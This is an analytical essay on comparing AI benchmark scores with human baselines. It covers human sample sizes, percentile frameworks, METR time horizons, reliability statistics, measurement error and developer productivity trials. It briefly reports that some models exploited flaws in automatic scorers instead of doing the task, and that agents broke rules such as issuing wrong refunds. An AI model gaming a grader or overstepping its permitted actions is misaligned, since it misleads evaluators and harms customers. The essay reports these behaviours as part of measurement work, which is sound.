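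In the Policy Lab's collection of baselines, the human score on VPCT, a test of visual reasoning, comes from three volunteers, and the one on SimpleBench comes from nine people. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A model that scores 65% could be above or below "human level" depending on which of the two its developer cites.

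Some baselines don't measure what a reader would expect. The expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, is an estimate from the paper that introduced the test. The 79.6% for PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, 40 strong undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and the 35% is the share of problems that at least one team solved. That share can be much higher than any single team's score. For example, two teams that each solve 20% of the problems could together solve anywhere from 20% to 40%.

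Some of these faults favour models and others favour humans. Crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, so models could easily exceed the "average human", whereas a collective score makes humans look stronger than any one team was.

Wei and colleagues recommend more rigour and transparency, and provide a checklist for reporting baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, says that evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Evaluators should also give the human results and describe any differences between the human and model versions of the test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

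A good report would let a reader see that "human performance" on MATH meant one student. It wouldn't make the sample larger, and recruiting specialists for a long test is expensive.

### Skilled adults or a cross-section of adults?

Even with perfect data, evaluators have to choose whom to test. For most of their levels, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". For Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want to cover a wide range of people but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge people acquire at school and as adults.

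Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

To assess a system, evaluators first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard. Their formats should also vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

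Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Equal access to tools is fair but can change what a task measures. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators will have to decide which tools to allow for each test.

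Evaluators then calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentiles are its cognitive profile. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

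A system's percentile among all adults can differ greatly from its percentile among skilled adults. Suppose 1,000 adults take a programming test, and only 50 of them can program. A system that outperforms everyone except 30 of the programmers is at the 97th percentile of all the adults. But it beats only 20 of the 50 programmers, so it is at the 40th percentile of people with the skill. In Levels of AGI, it would fall short of "Competent", which requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

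If a system outperforms everyone who lacks the skill, the two percentiles have a simple relationship:

$$P = 1 - s(1-q)$$

Here $P$ is the share of the whole sample that the system outperforms, $q$ is the share of skilled people it outperforms, and $s$ is the share of the sample with the skill. In the example, $s$ is 0.05 and $q$ is 0.4, so $P$ is 0.97. Even a system at the 99th percentile of this sample would only be at the 80th percentile of programmers, still below "Expert". For a skill that 95% of the sample has, such as basic reading, the same $q$ of 0.4 gives a $P$ of 0.43, so the choice of group hardly matters.

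The invented ladder has this problem too. Its fourth band mentions "skilled humans" and its fifth only "humans". If "humans" means adults in general, the programming system exceeds 97% of them and could plausibly get the top label, even though it is worse than most of the skilled humans mentioned in the fourth band.

Burnell and colleagues' choice makes sense for faculties such as attention, which nearly everyone uses every day. It is less suitable for specialist knowledge, which their framework includes under memory. A hospital that wants to know whether a system can read X-rays will compare it with radiologists. Knowing that the system beats 99% of adults with a high-school education is little help if most of them have never read an X-ray.

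Burnell and colleagues published hypothetical profiles. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the better benchmarks in other areas are public, so models may have trained on the answers. In March and April 2026, Google DeepMind invited researchers to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, according to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026).

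### Placing people on the Epoch scale

New human studies are slow and expensive, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to use existing ones. It treated groups of people like AI models, added their published benchmark scores to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated each group's capability with the same S-shaped curve as for the models. The published scores fell roughly into four groups: crowd workers and other non-specialists, skilled people outside their field, PhD-level specialists, and a few exceptional individuals. A fifth group contained collective results from specialists.

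| Group | Capability | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

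On this scale, skilled generalists are just below Claude 3 Opus, and domain experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab concluded that the best models had passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It extended the trend and expected them to reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

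Each value depends on only two to four scores, many of them from the flawed baselines described earlier. The "top performer" is two people, the maths medallist and the best player on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The medallist's score covers MATH problems of all difficulties, but the lab used it for only the hardest ones, on which the medallist would presumably have done worse. This uncertainty about the target makes it hard to trust a forecast that is precise to within ten months, and the lab itself advises caution.

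The two expert groups tested on GPQA Diamond scored 69.7% and 81.2%. With a slope of 1, the higher-scoring group is 0.63 units more capable, and with a slope of 2, it is 0.32 units more capable. Both differences are larger than the 0.27 units between domain experts and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data. If GPQA Diamond were the only benchmark, GPT-5 could therefore rank above or below experts depending on which group was used. The lab's estimate lies between these extremes because it included both scores, along with the one from MMLU.

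### How average people overtook the experts

The values in the table come from technical and scientific benchmarks. When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above skilled generalists and domain experts.

This happened because the scale measures how hard a benchmark is for AI. Suppose models do so badly on a set of visual puzzles that its estimated difficulty is 3. Ordinary people score 88% on it, and since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, their capability comes out at 5. Experts who weren't tested on the puzzles score 73% on a science test with a difficulty of 2, so their capability comes out at only 3, even though they would probably have done at least as well on the puzzles as ordinary people.

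The lab tried estimating some of the missing scores. This moved most of the expert groups back above average humans, but average humans still seemed to be placed too high. For its main analysis, the lab therefore removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for models.

Removing these benchmarks is defensible if the results are only about technical work. But the lab kept benchmarks on which difficulty for people roughly matches difficulty for AI, so the human groups unsurprisingly came out in the expected order. That order is therefore only weak evidence that one scale fits both people and machines. Without the eight benchmarks, the scale also can't show whether models have caught up with people on tasks that people find easy.

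### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. In the new model, each person or AI system has four abilities, and benchmarks draw on them in different proportions. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, as in an ordinary average. The lab also expanded its human data to nine groups, including two groups of high-school students.

The new model has far more to estimate but little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the calculation gave different ability estimates from the same data, so the lab added two assumptions. One was that a new version of an AI model is usually better than the last. The other ranked the human groups, so that, for example, domain experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything,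 and a committee at least as good as its members. The lab estimated the size of the gaps from the data.

With both assumptions, the best models compared with people as follows:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models against people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average humans, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | probably above every human group |
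| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | below people, but no recent model took these tests |

"Fluid intelligence" here means solving abstract puzzles, and "agentic capabilities" means working through long tasks.

The lab is cautious about the result for science, even though it looks like a clear case of exceeding humans. Every model since 2023 is above the human groups on this ability, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The tests reward recall across a whole field, and a person's knowledge of a field is patchy. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

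The model assumes the order of the human groups, so it can't be used to check that order. It could not reveal, for example, that experts were worse than other people at some kind of puzzle. The lab also tested how well each version of the model predicted scores that the lab had left out. Adding the human order alone made no noticeable difference, and predictions improved only when the lab added the assumption about new versions of models. The human order is plausible, but its support comes from common sense rather than the benchmark scores.

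Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Those four runs placed the groups much lower on agentic capabilities, so models would soon pass all of them. On fluid intelligence, they placed the best models below average humans, while the other six placed them above. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well. The lab based its main results on the majority, but that majority is no reason to think the six runs are right, because all ten used the same data.

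The names of the groups changed too. The maths medallist was a "top performer" on the single scale and a "domain expert" on the new ones. The estimated MMLU score of 89.8% went from "domain expert" to "high school top performer". Neither score changed, so a model that matched the medallist would have dropped a grade between the two versions.

### The whole world as a yardstick

Romero and colleagues suggest choosing a reference group that leaves nobody out, the population of the world. They define the level of a question as

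$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. The base $B$ says how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If $B$ is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate what percentage of all people would answer each one correctly. They give a model the question, a description of the people who took the test and the percentage who got it right. The model then adjusts that percentage to account for age, health, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. For example, one question from the PISA school tests asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps, and 19% of the pupils got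 it right. If a model estimated that 5% of all people would (an invented figure), the question would be at level 1.30 with a base of 10. Without the adjustment, it would be at level 0.72.

Romero and colleagues tested the method on groups whose results they already knew. They told five language models how one subgroup had done, such as women or pupils from one country, and asked them to predict the result for everyone who had taken the test. The next table compares these predictions with using the subgroup's own result as the prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted success rates rose and fell in perfect step with the real ones.

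| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, a set of short reasoning puzzles, the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science in dozens of countries, all five models' adjustments gave a lower correlation than making no adjustment, and three also gave larger errors. Romero and colleagues call this a limitation that better models and training data could plausibly overcome.

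On TIMSS, the correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia. It was only about 0.02 in another group, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the predictions there were nearly useless. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets worse with cultural distance from the text that language models learn from. They may be right, but a method for estimating how the whole world would do also needs to work for the majority of people, who live outside the English-speaking countries where this one worked best.

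Estimating the world's results is also harder than the validation task, in which the subgroup was always part of the group to be predicted. The language models' estimates for the world varied widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. The true difference between the world and the pupils is unknown, but these figures can't all be close to it.

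Romero and colleagues used the estimates to check ADeLe's scales, which assumed a base of about 10 for every kind of demand. They found a base of about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 5.1 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. With those bases, about one person in 3,400 would succeed at a level 5 knowledge question, compared with one in ten at a level 5 comprehension question. The exact bases are unreliable because they depend on language models' guesses and a small number of hard questions, but they differ enough to cast doubt on whether a given level is equally rare across ADeLe's 18 dimensions.

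The world's population is also a strange standard for "human level", since it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be easier for AI to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. But they say they use the population only to set the scale's units, much as people once defined the metre by the size of the Earth. Anyone can then place pupils, surgeons or AI systems on the same scale and compare them.

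This is a good answer to the question of units. With reliable estimates, the scale could show that a typical surgeon is at level 3 in medical knowledge and an AI system at level 4. But whoever applies the label "exceeds humans" would still have to say whether "humans" means surgeons or everyone.

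## What does "reliably" require, and how sure is a placement?

If an evaluator compares a system with surgeons, "reliably exceeds humans" could mean that the system does better on average, that it does better on nearly every task, or that it gets the same good result each time it repeats a task. The OECD requires a system to show its abilities "consistently and reliably" but gives no success rate, so its rule doesn't settle which meaning applies.

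### Average, breadth and repetition

Suppose people succeed on 70% of their attempts at each of ten tasks. One AI system, the specialist, always succeeds on eight of the tasks and always fails the other two. Another, the all-rounder, succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task.

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks on which it beats people | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
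| Tasks it completes eight times out of eight | 8 of 10 | 1.7 of 10, on average |

Both systems exceed people on average, but only the all-rounder exceeds them on every task. An employer who needs the same job done every week would still be better off with the specialist, unless the job is one of the two it fails.

Even a high success rate falls quickly with repetition. A system that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has a chance of

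$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

of succeeding eight times in a row. People fail too, of course. Someone who succeeds 85% of the time has only a 27% chance of eight successes in a row. The system is therefore more reliable than the person, but it will still fail at least once in most runs of eight. "Reliably exceeds humans" can be true of a system that nobody would call reliable.

Real averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for example, agents working alone on the company's own research succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models.

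### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, includes the success rate in its measure of capability. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

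$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ says how quickly its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which $p$ is 80%. (These percentages are response probabilities, like the 67% in the Bookmark method.)

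A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals are new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced employee.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two figures determine the curve's slope, $\beta$. Raising the odds of success from even to 4 to 1 requires a task about 11 times shorter, or 3.4 halvings. This gives a $\beta$ of about 0.41, so each doubling in task length reduces the odds by about a third.

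If the same curve held up to 99%, the horizon at that success rate would be about seven seconds. This extrapolates too far to take literally, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to broken tasks. If set-up mistakes make two tasks in a hundred impossible, even a perfect system can't score 99%.

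Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success gives no information about reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR's reply to such questions is that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. That is a reasonable guess about how fast horizons grow, but it doesn't answer Marcus's point about how long they are now, because two horizons can double at the same pace while one stays a tenth as long as the other.

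Marcus gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives it an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The length of task the model can handle therefore falls from two working days to half a day when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

Sixteen hours is also the longest horizon that METR says it could measure reliably with the tasks it had in May 2026. In November it published an update that included more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But when AI was used to design new AI evaluations, a task that required judgement,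 METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR's researchers also think that measurement itself is getting harder (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Does a 50% horizon mean a coin toss on every task?

METR says a model's 50% success rate falls somewhere between an even chance on every task and consistent success on half the tasks with consistent failure on the rest. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

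This affects the chance of repeated success. Suppose GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the tasks with mixed results. If it attempted a random task of this length eight times, the chance of eight successes would be about 33%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always completes. With an even chance on every task, it would be 0.4%. Similarly, the 43% in the earlier example is the lowest possible chance for a system that averages 90%. If the system always completed nine tasks out of ten and never completed the tenth, the chance of eight successes on a random task would be 90%.

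A model whose failures are concentrated in certain tasks is easier to work with, because its users can give those tasks to someone else once they learn which ones they are.

### Have AI agents become more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from average success in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks and had each model attempt every task five times. One set was GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other was 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline.

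They borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** does the agent get the same outcome, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- **Robustness:** does it still succeed when someone rephrases the instructions, a tool fails or the data arrive in a different format?
- **Predictability:** does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds, and is it more confident when it is right?
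- **Safety:** how often does it break rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a booking, and how much harm results?

Twelve metrics cover these questions. The one for consistent outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. Five successes in five attempts give a task a value of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability. A hopeless system can therefore be perfectly consistent, so anyone who wants evidence for "the same good result every time" has to look at the success rate as well.

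Rabanser and colleagues found that models became much more accurate over 24 months but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed on some attempts, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their results vary more.

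The models worked well despite broken tools but were surprisingly sensitive to rephrased instructions. A customer who asks to "end my plan" may get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription". The confidence of recent models matched their success rates much better than that of older ones, and recent models broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

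The overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three parts of robustness, so those parts could barely improve, which flattens the overall trend. The separate results are therefore more informative than the total. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because including it would make an agent look excellent if it behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%.

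The study covers two sets of tasks with one software set-up for each, and its newest models are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show how consistent later models are. But it does show that a rise in average success is poor evidence of a similar rise in consistency. A developer that moved a system to "reliably exceeds humans" because of its average score would be assuming that consistency had risen similarly.

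How much consistency a system needs depends on who, if anyone, checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself. On the invented ladder, such a system could be placed at "useful under supervision" with a success rate far too low for the top band.

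### What does it cost to prove reliability?

If a system's true success rate is $r$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $r^n$. To support a claim of at least 99% success with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs enough trials that a system with a rate of exactly 99% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

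That means about 300 trials without a failure. A claim of 90% needs only 29, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000. Six successes in six attempts, the most a model can achieve on one of METR's tasks, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

A single failure doesn't disprove the claim, but an evaluator who allows for one has to plan about 470 trials. Even a system that fails half as often as the claim allows, with a true success rate of 99.5%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

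For an AI system, 300 trials may be affordable. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy cyber range cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. Human attempts are much more expensive. If a task takes an expert 20 hours, 300 attempts take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. One expert can't make all 300, because she would remember the solution after the first. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, which is enough to estimate roughly how long a task takes but not how often experts fail at it.

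The trials also have to be independent. Running 50 tasks six times each produces 300 results, but if the system always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information. Success on all 50 tasks would then support a success rate of about 94%, not the 99% that 300 independent successes would support. Related tasks cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and that METR gives large families less weight for this reason.

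Some standards are too strict to prove by trials alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Trials would need three billion flight hours without such an error to support it.

### Which side of the cut is a system on?

Even a label that refers only to the average can be wrong, because a score is an estimate. Its standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. For a test with $n$ independent questions and a success rate of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 78% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Halving that error would require four times as many questions.

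Suppose a system scores 78 on the invented ladder, with a standard error of 3. The top band starts at 80, so the system gets the label "comparable to skilled humans". If its errors follow a bell curve and the evaluator has no other information about the system, the chance that its true score is in the top band is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{78 - 80}{3}\right) \approx 25\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

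The cut score can be uncertain too, since another panel of judges might have set it higher or lower. If its standard error is 2 points and the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$ points, and the chance that the evaluator is wrong to withhold the top label rises to about 29%.

The 25% chance depends heavily on the assumption that the evaluator has no other information. Suppose the evaluator knows from other tests that systems of this kind have true scores around 70, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 78 is then probably a little too high. The best estimate of the true score drops to about 76, and the chance that it is above a fixed cut of 80 drops from 25% to about 5%.

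Developers can also exploit luck. If a company tests five versions of a system, each with a true score of 78 and a standard error of 3, the chance that at least one of them scores 80 or more is about 77%. The company could announce that version as its first to "reliably exceed humans", and readers couldn't tell from the published standard error that it had tested four others.

Time horizons have much larger errors than this. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Precision is limited mainly by the shortage of long tasks, as only 31 in the larger set take eight hours or more. In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that the results would show that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.5, but that the intervals would be too wide to show that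 it was better than Opus 4.6.

### Errors that more questions won't fix

A standard error covers only random variation. Other errors push every score in the same direction, and a longer test of the same kind shrinks the standard error without correcting them.

Scores rise when test questions leak into training data. If a system saw a tenth of the questions in training and got all of those right, an overall score of 78% means it got only about 76% of the others right. The lower figure better predicts how it will do on new questions. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test.

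Wrong answer keys usually lower scores. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a system's answers never match a wrong key, its score of 78% corresponds to a true success rate of about 82%, which is above the cut. Some benchmarks have far more errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including incorrect solutions and ambiguous instructions. They found that all the agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

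Faulty answer keys distort results most near the top of the scale, where models make few real errors. Ho and colleagues note that such keys also help explain why scores can stop rising before they reach 100%. On MMLU, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the newsletter Understanding AI points out that differences within this narrow range could be random noise. A cutoff at 80 puts all of these models safely in the top band, but with a cutoff at 90, a model's label might depend on which questions have faulty keys.

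The ranking of the best models can depend on how much computation they use. Many models have settings for how much they use on each problem, and higher settings usually cost more. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its "max" setting. At the lower "xhigh" setting, the top models are tied at 62. A buyer who can't afford the "max" setting won't get the performance that put the model in the lead.

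Tools matter for the same reason. Burnell and colleagues compare the software around a model to a calculator, which makes a person better at arithmetic without making them more intelligent. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use. The effect isn't always large. METR tested Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and found no significant difference from METR's usual set-up. But small effects can matter when models are close together. Ho and colleagues placed the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, which is at most 5 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Many of the scores they used came from outside sources with different set-ups.

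*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that rankings of agents also vary with the mix of task difficulties, the time allowed and the judge who scores the work. METR's staff check for runs where a model exploited a flaw in the automatic scorer instead of doing the task, and rescore them if necessary, but two careful teams could disagree about some of those runs.

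The statistical analysis can also contain mistakes. METR (2026) found an error in how it fitted its curves, and correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models changed less because they were in the middle of METR's range of tasks. Recent models were near the end, where the results depend more on the analyst's choices. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's curve has the wrong shape between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A small error in a model's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot within that range, which includes the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

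Finally, the human completion times used for comparison also contain errors. METR had no valid measured times for 29% of its tasks and used experts' estimates instead. Of the 31 longest tasks, only five had measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Random uncertainty in the human times made the intervals only 14% wider. But if the times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37.

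The time it takes for horizons to double changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. That would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

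## Do systems in higher bands do better at real work?

Systems with higher test scores usually do better at real work, but a score is a poor guide to how well a system does that work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an example. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for the model on SWE-bench Verified and relays press reports of Epoch AI's result on FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a third result. If evaluators read these percentages as composite scores, the same model would get both the top and the bottom label of the invented ladder.

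| Test | Task | Fable 5 | Label on the invented ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing problems in software | 95.5% | reliably exceeds humans |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | very hard mathematics | 87% | reliably exceeds humans |
| Remote Labor Index | whole freelance projects | 15.8% | early research |

### Software: faster or slower?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on each solution. In early 2025 the best models solved about half of them without help, so it seemed safe to assume that they would save programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, checked this in a randomised trial for METR. (Hobbs and colleagues cited this trial.)

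Sixteen developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had listed 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of almost 40%.

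Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their own code very well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The models missed unwritten conventions, and they were unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Becker and colleagues call this part of their evidence speculative, and the trial was too small to test the reasons separately. They also think AI may well have saved time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

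METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was off limits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit and 50% on those they hold back, and that the second group would make up 30% of their working time without AI. The trial would find a saving of 4%, while the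 true saving would be about 18%. (All these figures are invented.)

A survey avoids this problem but depends on people's impressions. In one by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. They put the factor for March 2025 at 1.3, although developers in the first trial, which was running then, were slower with AI. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. AI tools probably save programmers more time than they did in early 2025, but nobody has a good measurement of how much.

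### Software: would anyone accept the patch?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's results with the judgment of project maintainers, who decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, to accept. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who or what had written them.

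The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

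Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests even though they broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests almost equally often, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the faults, so it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Its results also support the ranking, at least roughly, because approval rates rose from older models to newer ones, though perhaps more slowly than test scores did.

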